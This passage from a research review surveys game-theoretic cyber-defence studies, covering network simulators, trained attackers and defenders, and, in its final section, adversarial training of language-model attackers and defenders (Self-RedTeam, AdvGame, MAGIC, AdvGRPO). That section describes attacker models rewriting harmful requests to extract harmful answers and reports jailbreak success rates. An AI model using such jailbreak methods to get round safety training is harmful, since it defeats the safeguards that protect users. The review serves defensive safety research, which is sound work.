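| Equilibrium | Defender | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal defence | Reimages aggressively or threatens to | Does nothing | Attacker gets nothing |
| Maximal attack | Does little or nothing | Probes aggressively | Defender does badly |
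| Sharing | Moderate | Moderate | Both achieve their aims |
| Fighting | Active | Active | Neither does well |

A defender who cares only about confidentiality can always achieve maximal defence by keeping the servers offline. Reimaging one server per time step, for example, would keep about seven of the ten down at any moment. Few companies could accept that, so the defender needed availability in 36 of the 43 versions.

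In 18 of those versions, the defender detected every probe. Against a control attacker, a maximal-defence equilibrium always existed. Against a disrupting attacker, who benefits from the downtime that reimaging causes, it existed only if each probe substantially reduced the attacker's payoff or the threshold was high. When the threshold was high, maximal-attack equilibria also existed, so the same environment could end with either side giving up. A defender who could commit publicly to aggressive reimaging might be able to choose which side gave up.

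In the other 18, the defender detected 20, 50 or 70 percent of probes, and maximal defence was much harder to sustain. If a side needed at least half the servers, every equilibrium was either maximal attack or fighting. If a minority of servers was enough, sharing was the most common result.

This makes sense if the deterrent is a rule that responds to probes. The defender loses nothing by following such a rule while the attacker stays away, so neither side has a reason to change. But the rule only deters an attacker who expects the response. If the defender detects 20 percent of probes, it misses three in a row 51 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if it detects 70 percent. Wellman and Prakash had already concluded from the six earlier versions that reliable detection is valuable because it makes deterrence work. A defender who can reset servers quickly but misses most probes should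 therefore probably improve detection first.

### Denial-of-service floods

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines flood a service with traffic until legitimate users can't reach it. The MOTAG defence hides the service behind proxies, relay machines whose addresses only authenticated clients know, so the attacker needs an insider among the clients to find one. After the attacker floods a proxy, the defender moves it to a new address and shuffles its clients among several proxies.

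Suppose there are 100 clients on ten proxies, and one client is an insider. The first flood narrows the suspects to the ten clients on the flooded proxy. If the defender then gives each of them a separate proxy, the next flood identifies the insider.

This defence moves only in reaction to a flood, so it works only if the insider attacks soon after learning an address. Venkatesan, Albanese and colleagues (2016), in *A Moving Target Defense Approach to Mitigate DDoS Attacks against Proxy-Based Architectures*, developed a "proxy harvesting" attack that exploits this weakness by having insiders quietly collect addresses before the flood begins.

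Wright, Venkatesan and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense Against DDoS Attacks*, tested strategies from earlier papers against each other, using between 10 and 20 strategies per side and 41 versions of the environment. Several strategies proved stable in equilibrium. The defender's included moving servers before any attack and blocking suspected insiders, and the attacker's included delaying the attack.

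Delaying is a good strategy for an attacker when the defence waits for a flood before moving, while a defender who moves early makes the addresses the attacker has collected useless. But moving also disrupts legitimate users. MOTAG's designers had evaluated it without game theory, so they had not shown when a defender would choose it against an attacker who adapts. The best strategies varied considerably with the conditions, and the 2016 study gives guidelines for when each is likely to be most effective.

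### Intrusions on attack graphs

An intruder often needs several steps to reach anything valuable. They might guess a password, log in to one server and then use it to break into another. An attack graph represents these steps. Each node is a capability the attacker might gain, and each link is an exploit that leads from one capability to the next. *Multi-Stage Attack Graph Security Games* (Nguyen, Wright and colleagues, 2017) turns the attack graph into a game between an intruder and a network administrator.

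In each time step, the attacker sees exactly which nodes it holds and chooses others to attack. It can attack some nodes only if it holds all the nodes leading to them, while others require only one. At the same time, the defender chooses any nodes to protect. Protecting a node removes the attacker from it and blocks any attack on it during that step. Attacks on unprotected nodes succeed with known probabilities. For every goal node the attacker holds, it earns a reward and the defender incurs a penalty. Each side's actions also reduce its own payoff, so the game is general-sum.

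The defender doesn't see which nodes the attacker holds. It gets an alert or no alert from each node, and either may be wrong. Suppose a node sends an alert 90 percent of the time when the attacker holds it and 10 percent of the time when the attacker doesn't. If the defender thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker holds the node, one alert raises this only to 50 percent. A second alert raises it to 90 percent if nothing has changed in the meantime. A defender who responds to every alert will therefore waste a lot of money, and can do better by keeping track of earlier alerts.

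With 29 nodes, the defender has about 537 million possible sets of nodes to protect at each time step. Nguyen and colleagues therefore wrote heuristics that look for good sets. One heuristic, value propagation, works backwards from the goals. If a goal is worth 30 to the attacker and the last exploit costs 2 and works half the time, trying that exploit is worth roughly 0.5 × 30 − 2 = 13. If the step before it costs 1 and works 80 percent of the time, it is worth about 0.8 × 13 − 1 = 9.4. The attacker then picks targets at random, favouring the more valuable ones.

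A second heuristic works forwards from the attacker's current position. It simulates many random intrusions, finds the goals with the highest payoffs, and attacks the nodes that appear most often on the way to them.

The defender has a version of each heuristic. Because it can't see the attacker's position, it keeps a set of possible positions, updates their probabilities after every round of alerts, and plans against the likely ones. To do this, it has to assume that the attacker uses a particular heuristic. The payoff table tests this assumption by also including pairs in which it is wrong. Simpler defenders protect goal nodes, entry points, bottlenecks or random nodes.

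Nguyen and colleagues varied the kind of graph, how many nodes required all their predecessors, and how noisy the alerts were. The more sophisticated heuristics beat several simple ones and continued to do well as these settings changed. This suggests that defenders benefit from tracking the intruder's likely position even when the alerts are unreliable.

*Stable Profiles in Simulation-Based Games via Reinforcement Learning and Statistics* (Wright, 2019) used the same game with 8 attacker and 50 defender strategies, for 400 strategy pairs. The graphs had 29 and 30 nodes, and each game lasted ten time steps. Of the 50 defender strategies, 40 tracked the attacker's position, but many of these were the same heuristic with different settings.

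### Testing the equilibrium against new settings

As in any restricted game, the equilibria in these studies hold only among the hand-written strategies. Testing more environments, as the Michigan researchers did, shows whether a result depends on the noise or the costs, but it can't reveal a missing strategy.

Wright tested for missing strategies in the attack-graph game by sampling new ones. The test began with an equilibrium among 10 attacker and 12 defender strategies. The attacker kept its mixture while the defender tried random settings of a heuristic with three adjustable numbers. If at least 5 percent of all settings would improve the defender's payoff, the chance of drawing 45 in a row that don't is below 10 percent. A long enough run of draws without an improvement is therefore evidence that improvements are rare. Wright's procedure uses this principle and corrects for repeating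 the test. When the test fails, the procedure adds a better strategy, as double oracle does, and retests.

The original equilibrium was not stable by this standard, since more than 5 percent of random settings beat it. Wright ran the procedure 700 times, with up to three rounds each. It classified the final equilibrium as stable in 27 percent of the runs and was wrong in only 1 percent. But it missed about two thirds of the stable equilibria, so a failed test is weak evidence against a defence.

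Random settings are also an easy test, because a real opponent would search for good ones. In a second experiment, the defender used simulated annealing, a search that moves from one setting to a similar one and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. With up to ten rounds, 93 percent of 97 runs ended with a certified equilibrium, and all the certificates appeared to be correct. But this search tried only five settings at a time, and the test ignored payoff gains of 1.3 or less to avoid mistaking noise for improvement. Each run took 40 to 120 hours on one processor.

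Both experiments varied only the defender's strategy, and only within one family of heuristics, so their results may not hold for an attacker with a new strategy or a defender who uses a different kind of rule. When Wright later replaced the random settings with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, the agents found strategies that beat the best hand-written ones.

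## Network defence studies with trained attackers and defenders

Researchers now commonly train network defenders by reinforcement learning instead of writing rules for them, but they seldom train the attacker too. They usually test the defender in a simulator against one or a few scripted attackers. The best-known simulator is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), the basis of a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges.

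In the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, a team of five agents defends a company network for 500 time steps. The agents can inspect a machine, remove malware, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up decoys. They lose points when simulated users can't work or reach a service and when the attacker completes a damaging action, so scores are negative. A team that does nothing scores about −6,600. The attacker chooses its actions using a fixed table of probabilities. For example, once it fully controls a machine and has explored the surrounding part of the network, it attacks the organisation's operations half the time and degrades services the other half, whatever the defenders have done.

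A defender trained against a scripted attacker can overfit by learning tactics that work only against that script. Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, describe this problem in a British defence research programme, where most projects had used no more than five networks or attackers. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, an account of an earlier CAGE challenge, reports that hierarchical agents, which split the task between levels of control, learned the most effective defences. It also reports that the defenders' strategies varied with the attacker's, so a ranking of defenders against one script may not hold against another.

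### What a CAGE 4 score measures

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the two trained defenders that other researchers use as reference points, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They measured average scores of −191 and −131, close to the published −194 and −130, but found that the scores partly reflect things other than how well the defenders keep the attacker out.

Actions in CAGE 4 take time, and the simulator discards any order sent to a busy agent without giving an error message. It also deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, including discarded orders, and the challenge's published reward tables don't list this penalty. Both reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, check whether an agent is busy before sending it an order. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost about 100 more points per episode and H-MARL lost 146 more,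 almost entirely from penalties for discarded orders. H-MARL's agents carried out the same actions with and without the check in all 100 episodes.

Each entry in the table is the average score over one set of 100 episodes, so the first row differs slightly from the averages above. Rice and colleagues wrote the modified attacker themselves.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attacker | −187 | −136 |
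| Restore charges included in that score | −77 | −37 |
| Usual attacker, busy check off | −287 | −282 |
| Modified attacker | −1,116 | −843 |

Penalties for restoring machines make up 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders in the first row, so the gap mostly reflects how often each one restores machines, not how well it stops intrusions. This is less of a problem for a payoff table, because the penalty hardly depends on the attack. KEEP loses about 77 points to it against the usual attacker and 74 against the modified one, while H-MARL loses about 37 and 41. An analyst can treat such a penalty as a property of the defence and keep the game zero-sum, but still has to decide whether one point is the right penalty for restoring a machine.

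Random variation is a bigger obstacle. The official evaluation fixes the random events in the network but not the random choices of the trained agents. Those choices account for 89 percent of the variance in KEEP's results, so giving every attacker-defender pair the same scenarios would remove little of the noise. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, which is too small a gap to show which is better if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's.

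Against the modified attacker, KEEP's standard error rises to 32.4 points, so reaching the same precision takes about 26 times as many episodes. If the same holds in other simulators, the noisiest cells in a payoff table will be those for the strongest attacks, which an equilibrium is also most likely to use.

Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues fixed some defects in KEEP's training program and trained the agent from scratch with three random seeds, which gave final averages of −317, −219 and −190. A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence about the method that produced it. Rice and colleagues also examined five published comparisons, including the leaderboard, and found that none gave all the information needed to compare the scores, such as the agent version used and what the reported spread measured.

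### Attackers that adapt to a trained defender

Rice and colleagues made the modified attacker by changing six of the eight rows in the usual attacker's probability table and making it return more often to machines it already controlled. They used no search or machine learning, yet both defenders lost about six times as many points against this attacker.

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such attackers. A language model reads a summary of earlier attacks and plans a new one, and a second model turns the plan into a Python program. The program runs in the simulator against a trained defender, and the planner learns from the result. The attacks increased the losses of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628 percent compared with the default scripted attacker. In another simulator, Cyberwheel, they eliminated more than 99 percent of the defender's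 reward. These two percentages are both large, but they aren't comparable, because a percentage change depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. The attackers also learned behaviour that the scripts lacked, such as avoiding decoys.

Testing against more scripted attackers doesn't necessarily expose the same weaknesses. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers from the Trident project, and KEEP lost fewer points to seven of them than to the usual attacker. An average over all eight would have made KEEP look safer than the standard test does.

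Like other adaptive tests, these experiments do not let the defender adapt to the modified attacker. A payoff table can still show whether that attacker changes which defence is the better choice. In the table above, H-MARL loses less than KEEP against both attackers, so it dominates KEEP and the equilibrium does not mix the two. Finding out whether a retrained defender could do much better against the modified attacker would take another round of training.

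### The first studies to train both sides

In 2019, two groups replaced hand-written strategies with trained ones for both attacker and defender. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* models moving-target defence as a game in which neither side sees the full state of the system. It combines double oracle with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term value of each possible action.

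Wright and colleagues trained neural-network strategies for the attack-graph game over dozens of rounds, producing mixed strategies far stronger than the published heuristics. Their history-aware training lowered regret at each stage.

### Several learning methods per side

In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) address two practical difficulties with this approach. Training a response takes a great deal of computation, and it is not obvious which of the many methods now available for training defenders will work best against a given mixture of attackers.

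Their remedy for slow training is potential-based reward shaping. An attacker that is rewarded only for reaching a distant target gets little guidance early on, so the analyst adds a bonus for progress. A careless bonus can change what the attacker learns to do. If it earned a point for every machine it captured, it might let the defender take a machine back so that it could capture it again. Potential-based shaping prevents this by scoring each state of the network with a function Φ, such as the fraction of machines the attacker holds, and paying the change in that score:

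bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. When the attacker loses a machine, it has to pay back the bonus it got for capturing it. Added up over an episode of T steps, with discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel:

total bonus = γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the analyst sets Φ to zero at the end of the episode, the total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every strategy. The best response therefore doesn't change, although the learner may find it much sooner.

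Palmer and colleagues extended double oracle to use several response oracles, so that different learning algorithms can train responses to the same opposing mixture. The payoff table then shows how the resulting agents compare. Using several algorithms should also make the estimate of exploitability more reliable, since one algorithm can miss weaknesses that another finds.

*AI vs. AI*, Miles's poster on the British programme, reports results for a multiple-response-oracle framework developed by BAE Systems. The framework outputs a mixture of defence agents, weighted by the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. Exploitability here includes only the attacker's gain from switching to the best response it can find, and excludes the defender's regret.

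| Simulator | Attacker's learning method | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | Deep reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The two simulators score games differently, so only the changes within each row are meaningful. True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current mixture and gain nothing. The −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the attackers already in the pool. Miles describes this as the desired outcome, and it is better for the defender than a gain of 39.52. But failed training could also produce a negative number, and its size doesn't measure how strong the defence is. There is less reason to suspect failed training in the PrimAITE result, because the search there still found a small improvement.

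### CyGym and unknown exploits

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) built *CyGym*, a simulator specifically for game-theoretic analysis, on which Lanier and colleagues later tested their method for choosing cells. Its machines have operating systems, applications and vulnerabilities taken from a US government database. They also run legitimate jobs, and the defender earns points for each job completed. The attacker probes machines and launches exploits. The defender can scan for intrusions, clean or upgrade machines, block connections, or restore the network from a saved copy, which discards all work done since the save.

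The game is general-sum, because the defender's losses include unfinished work and penalties for its own actions. The attacker doesn't know the layout of the network at first, and the defender doesn't know which machines the attacker controls. The defender's scanner learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual, so the attacker can affect its chances of being caught by choosing how noisily to move. Most earlier security games gave every attack a fixed probability of detection.

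A zero-day is an exploit that the defender doesn't know about. Zero-days are hard to model with game theory because it normally assumes that each side knows what the other could do. Lanier and Vorobeychik model the exploit as private information. Both sides know a probability distribution over possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which one it has. Once the attacker uses the exploit, the defender learns about it. The solution is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can on average given what it knows.

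An invented example shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose the attacker has exploit Z1 or Z2 with equal probability. Z1 succeeds 80 percent of the time against defence D1 and 20 percent against D2, and these rates are reversed for Z2. If the defender can't tell which exploit the attacker has, the attack succeeds 50 percent of the time on average, whatever mixture of D1 and D2 the defender uses. If the defender knows, it can choose the right defence every time, and the attack succeeds only 20 percent of the time.

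In CyGym, knowing more about the possible exploits helped the defender most when there were few of them. As the list of possible exploits grew, each one worked on fewer machines and the defender did better if the total number of vulnerabilities stayed fixed, but the attacker did better if that number grew too. The method needs such a list, and Lanier and Vorobeychik suggest treating all the exploits on it as equally likely if nothing better is known. This covers uncertainty about which listed exploit an attacker has, but not kinds of exploit missing from the list.

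### How CyGym finds a response

At each time step, a player in CyGym chooses a type of action, a set of machines and sometimes an exploit. Ten machines alone give 1,024 possible sets. Ordinary reinforcement learning copes badly with such combinations, so the response oracle, called DOAR, searches for a good action with the help of a critic, a neural network trained to predict the long-term value of any action in the current state:

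1. For each machine separately, list every action that targets only that machine, plus the option of doing nothing.
2. Ask the critic for the value of each and keep the best five.
3. Pick one of the five at random, favouring the more valuable ones.
4. Merge the picks for all the machines into one joint action.

The number of evaluations this search needs grows in proportion to the number of machines, while the number of possible sets doubles with each added machine. But Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that the search can miss attacks that are useful only in combination. The merged action also has a single type, so a machine may end up with an action that the search didn't pick for it. Lanier and Vorobeychik argue that double oracle needs only a better response in each round, not the best one. That is enough for the loop to make progress, but not to determine when it has finished.

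### The Volt Typhoon case

Lanier and Vorobeychik applied this to Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that US agencies say has compromised critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The simulated network starts with ten machines, including three domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts and permissions. The attacker holds some machines at the start, and each episode lasts 30 steps. Training adds a reward-shaping bonus, with the fraction of compromised machines as the potential, but the results below exclude this bonus.

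The study compared the trained strategies with simple ones. The defender on a fixed schedule scans every seven days and resets everything every 30. The table gives the attacker's average payoff in the version without a zero-day.

| Attacker | Trained defence | Random defence | No defence | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1,328 | 1,429 | 1,274 | 840 |
| Random | 1,085 | 1,176 | 1,237 | 1,044 |
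| No attack | 971 | 991 | 918 | 702 |

The trained attacker does better than the other two against the trained defence, as it should at an equilibrium. Random attacks earn more than it does against the fixed schedule. An attacker who does nothing still gets 971 points, because the machines it holds from the start keep earning them.

The trained attacker earns slightly more against the trained defence than against no defence. This can still be an equilibrium because, facing that attacker, the defender gets −15 with the trained defence, compared with −38 with no defence and −442 with the fixed schedule. The schedule limits the attacker's payoff more than any other defence, but it disrupts so much work that it is by far the worst for the defender. A company that cared more about stolen data than lost work would need different payoffs, and probably a different defence. In the version with a zero-day,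 though, the trained defence reduces the trained attacker's payoff, from 954 with no defence to 612.

In these comparisons, Lanier and Vorobeychik tried only two alternatives for the attacker and three for the defender, all of them simple. The results rule out a few profitable changes but put no upper limit on exploitability, so Lanier and Vorobeychik go too far in taking them as confirmation that the trained pair is an approximate equilibrium. The experience with the CAGE 4 defenders suggests that a newly trained attacker would be a much harder test.

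When legitimate work was worth more, the defender scanned less often, because scanning interrupts work. When defensive actions reduced its payoff enough, it stopped defending entirely. On larger networks, one scan was less likely to catch anything important, so the defender scanned less and the attacker compromised a larger share of machines. These results make economic sense, but they describe what is best for a defender with the assumed payoffs. If the resulting level of compromise is unacceptable, that is a reason to change the payoffs.

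### Scaling the response to thousands of machines

Even a search that looks at machines one at a time becomes slow when there are thousands of them. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) therefore adds a filter called MetaDOAR, which scores each machine before the search begins and keeps only the few with the highest scores. The score depends on the machine's number of connections, whether the player can see it, whether the attacker owns it, and the current state of the network. The number of machines kept grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so the experiments used one machine on a network of ten and four on a network of 10,000. The program also stores recent value estimates and reuses them when little has changed nearby.

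The filter may discard the best action, and the paper proves a limit on the damage. Suppose that in every state the best remaining action is worth at most Δ less than the best action overall. The player then loses at most Δ at the first step, γΔ at the second, γ²Δ at the third and so on, and the total is at most:

Δ / (1 − γ)

The experiments used γ = 0.99, so the limit is 100 times Δ. A filter that seems nearly harmless at each step could therefore produce a poor response. The proof also assumes that the player knows the exact value of every action and can infer the true state from its observations. Nobody knows Δ on a real problem, so the formula describes how errors build up but can't certify a particular defence.

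Lanier and Vorobeychik compared MetaDOAR with DOAR and five other learning methods in the Volt Typhoon setting, with 10 to 10,000 machines. The experiments used 10 to 15 rounds of double oracle and two random seeds, and measured the average payoff per machine at the final equilibrium. On 1,000 machines, MetaDOAR got 0.140 and DOAR got 0.070. On 10,000 machines, MetaDOAR got 0.010, DOAR got 0.006 and the best of the other methods got 0.007. On ten machines, several methods scored too close together to rank, given the large variation between seeds.

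The main problem is that this measure is hard to interpret. The paper defines the game as zero-sum, but it averages the attacker's and defender's payoffs, and in a zero-sum game that average is always zero. The simulated game must therefore be general-sum, as in the original CyGym. A higher average could then mean that the defender completed more work, that the attacker captured more machines, or both. It doesn't show that either side became harder to exploit, and the comparison doesn't measure exploitability.

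On a network of 1,000 machines, the average payoff settled after about three rounds. Lanier and Vorobeychik interpret this as convergence, but a stable payoff is weak evidence of it. The evidence that MetaDOAR needs fewer computing resources is stronger. On the largest networks, several other methods ran out of memory or became very slow, while MetaDOAR's memory use stayed at about 1.4 gigabytes. A convincing test of the defence would freeze it and train an unfiltered attacker against it on a network small enough for the full search.

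### Computing equilibria inside the learner

All these methods solve a table of complete strategies and train new ones in between. Nash Q-learning solves many small tables during training instead. In each state, the learner keeps an estimate of the long-term value of every pair of attacker and defender actions. After each step, it updates the estimate for the pair just played towards:

reward + γ × equilibrium value of the next state's table

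If the next state's table were the company's original two-by-two table of success rates, the learner would use the table's equilibrium value, 34 percent. An ordinary learner that looked only for the attacker's best outcome would use 70 percent, which would be correct only if the defender were sure to choose the wrong defence. The Nash Q-network, a 2025 method, uses neural networks to learn from equilibrium values in a cyber-defence simulation, which it treats as a zero-sum game.

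The advantage is that both sides learn in one training run, without building a pool of opponents. But solving a table at every step is practical only if each side has few actions, which rules out choosing arbitrary sets of machines on a large network. The basic method also assumes that both sides know the current state, whereas network defenders usually have to guess where the intruder is. In a general-sum game, the learner also needs a rule for choosing among several equilibria in every state. Double oracle avoids the first two difficulties because it compares whole strategies, which may include ways of dealing with uncertainty. It also produces a pool of attackers that can be used to test future defences.

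### From simulators to real networks

Double oracle needs a huge number of simulated attacks, so researchers usually choose fast simulators that leave out much of what happens on a real network. An emulator, which runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines, is more realistic but much slower. Miles describes CAESAR, which combines a simulator with an emulator. In the emulator, the defender works through a commercial security product and the attacker through Cobalt Strike, a tool that professional testers use to imitate intruders. The simulator offers the same actions. Training in the simulator and then transferring the agent was over 1,000 times faster than training in a real system. Miles reports a first successful transfer to the emulator but gives no score for the transferred agents.

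Miles and colleagues describe a trial on physical equipment that included sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. A trained defender called VIRA responded to a live attack by blocking specific connections. For instance, when the attacker tried to guess a password, VIRA blocked that type of connection between the two machines and left the rest of the network alone. The researchers judged its responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's. The trial is good evidence that a trained agent can operate real security controls, but it does not show how the agent would fare against an attacker who has studied it.

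Agents can also fail when the network changes, even if the simulator stays the same. The British programme used GPT-4 to generate 80 artificial networks and kept 20 for testing. Defenders trained on more networks did better on the unfamiliar ones. In a separate early experiment, agents trained on nine machines won 93.5 percent of episodes on a different nine-machine network, almost as many as agents trained on that network. Agents trained on nine machines won 88.4 percent on a network of 50, a figure Miles and colleagues call indicative. They also say that their trained defenders had successfully defended networks of at most about 20 machines, while a real network may have thousands. MetaDOAR reaches 10,000 machines, but only in an abstract simulator.

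Realistic detail doesn't help if the simulator handles it wrongly. A researcher comparing results from two simulators must know that their scores mean the same thing, and the CAGE 4 audit shows how easily they might not. A trained attacker may also exploit a fault in the simulator, as the Go opponent did with the scoring rules. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, so there are no operational records to check the simulators against.

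An analyst could reduce the problem by training agents in the simulator and estimating the final payoffs in the emulator. If each side has ten strategies and the equilibrium uses two per side, confirming it means estimating 36 cells of the payoff matrix, or 3,600 emulator runs at 100 runs per cell. If the payoffs change enough to make switching to another strategy profitable, the simulator's equilibrium doesn't hold in the emulator. This check covers only strategies that training in the simulator could produce. If the emulator is 1,000 times slower, an attacker that trains in an hour in the simulator would need about six weeks in the emulator, so searching for new attacks in the emulator is practical only with methods that learn from very few attempts.

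## Language models as attackers and defenders

A network simulator lists the moves open to each side and keeps track of which machines the attacker holds. When both sides are language models, the moves are pieces of text, which nobody can list, and deciding who won means judging what an answer contains. Treating red teaming as a game therefore takes a judge, usually another language model, as well as an attacker and a defender. A typical run has four steps:

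1. The program draws a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. The attacker model rewrites the request to mislead the defender, while keeping its purpose.
3. The defender model answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed.
4. The judge labels or scores the answer, and this becomes the payoff.

The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer to a harmful request. In many versions of the game, it also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request. A strategy here is a whole model with its instructions, so every round of training creates a new strategy. Each cell of the payoff table holds the average score over many seed requests.

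### Pools of attackers and defenders

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies PSRO to this game, with a pool of language models for each side. In each three-turn conversation, people write the first prompt and the attacker writes the other two. The judge scores harmful answers above zero and safe ones below zero, and the attacker also earns a bonus for variety.

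Ma and colleagues define exploitability as the sum of the attacker's and defender's regrets. Over 15 rounds, it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 points of the judge's score. Like every estimate from trained responses, the final figure is a lower limit. The models had only about three billion parameters and are now three years old, so the study's method is more useful than its numbers.

The approximate attack success rates between the first and last models, in percent, were:

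| | First attacker | Last attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First defender | 40 | 70 |
| Last defender | near 0 | 10 |

The last defender does better against both attackers and the last attacker does better against both defenders, so these four cells contain no cycle. Ma and colleagues argue that cycles were common in the middle of training, citing the fact that payoffs varied most at that stage. This is weak evidence, since payoffs also vary widely in these four cells, where one strategy on each side dominates.

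Their comparison with ordinary training is stronger evidence for the pool. A defender trained against one fixed attacker averaged −9.65 on the judge's scale against that attacker, which is safe, but +7.43 against an attacker from the pool. An attacker trained against one fixed defender averaged +10.02 against that defender and −6.90 against a defender from the pool.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) also trains against a population of opponents, to protect agents from prompt injection. Four other recent methods, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO, do not use a population.

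### Training two models against each other

These four methods train an attacker and a defender against each other's latest version. This is self-play in the broad sense, and it amounts to PSRO without the pool of earlier versions. The methods don't solve a payoff table, so they don't produce a mixture of strategies to deploy or an estimate of exploitability.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, which they first released in June 2025, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One model plays both attacker and defender. It reasons in private before each move, and the opponent sees only the final text. A judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for helping with harmless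 ones, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. The attacker, which rewrites a seed prompt, also gets a bonus if a harmful seed stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless.

Self-play training reduced attack success against the open model Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2 to 37.2 percent on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks reduced it to 50.5 percent. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversation. Without it, self-play reduced attack success to 27.2 percent, but the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9 to 21.0 percent.

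Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of attacks in self-play.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model for both roles, because a model that writes harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, dates from December 2025 and trains two separate models simultaneously. The game is general-sum because, if the attacker's payoff were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a proper refusal. AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or an evasive answer to a harmless one. A language model judges answers by picking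 the better of two, which such models do more reliably than giving scores.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (February 2026) trained an attacker model and a defender model in turns, freezing one while the other learned. The untrained attacker often refused to write attacks, so they first taught it 20 rewriting techniques, using examples with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. During the game, the attacker began to combine techniques in new ways, such as role-play with translation.

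*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) introduces AdvGRPO, a method based on GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. MAGIC also uses GRPO, but AdvGRPO first trains the attacker alone so that the defender doesn't win too easily at the start.

That first stage produces strong attackers. With up to five turns per conversation, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 91 percent of requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Before training, the same model with the same instructions succeeded on 60 percent. A version with its refusals removed succeeded on 55 percent, so willingness to attack is evidently not enough. Training against a stronger attacker also produced a more robust defender. Attacks from WildJailbreak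 succeeded 21.2 percent of the time against a defender trained with the 14-billion-parameter attacker, and 31.7 percent of the time against one trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker.

However, AdvGRPO's attackers came to frame their requests in only a few ways, and two published remedies didn't restore the variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why their defender still failed on 24 percent of prompts in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in other styles.

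All four methods were tried on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives the percentages each study reported on WildJailbreak. The AdvGRPO results are for its 14-billion-parameter attacker.

| Method | Attack success before | After | Harmless requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 | 8.5 | 100 | 94.4 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 | 19.8 | 99.2 | 96.8 |
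| AdvGRPO | 85.9 | 21.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 |

The starting model is the same in every row, but its attack success rate ranges from 69.6 to 86.4 percent. The studies used different judges, so comparing the final figures doesn't show which method is better. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless copy AdvGame's results into their own comparison. They report that their defenders answer 93.6 to 95.6 percent of the harmless requests in another benchmark, XSTest, compared with 81.2 percent for AdvGame. Neither method changed this rate much from that of the starting model, which answered 95.6 percent in their test and 82.4 percent in AdvGame's.

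The adapting attacker's contribution is less clear. When Paulus and colleagues stopped their attacker from improving, the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent. Scoring answers singly instead of in pairs raised it more, to 30.8 percent. In MAGIC, the defender failed less often with a fixed attacker (12.7 percent instead of 19.8), but it also answered fewer of the harmless XSTest requests (81.2 percent instead of 94.5). The benefit of an adapting attacker may therefore be fewer needless refusals.

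Wen and colleagues come closest to EGTA. They saved attackers and defenders from different stages of training and tested them against each other on 320 requests. The results eventually levelled off, which they interpret as an equilibrium. But they didn't compute an equilibrium from the table of results, and the table covers only one training run. A larger table would probably take little computing. A Self-RedTeam experiment takes two to four hours on four graphics processors, and testing ten attackers against ten defenders would need only 32,000 exchanges, at 320 per pair.

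### What an equilibrium would guarantee

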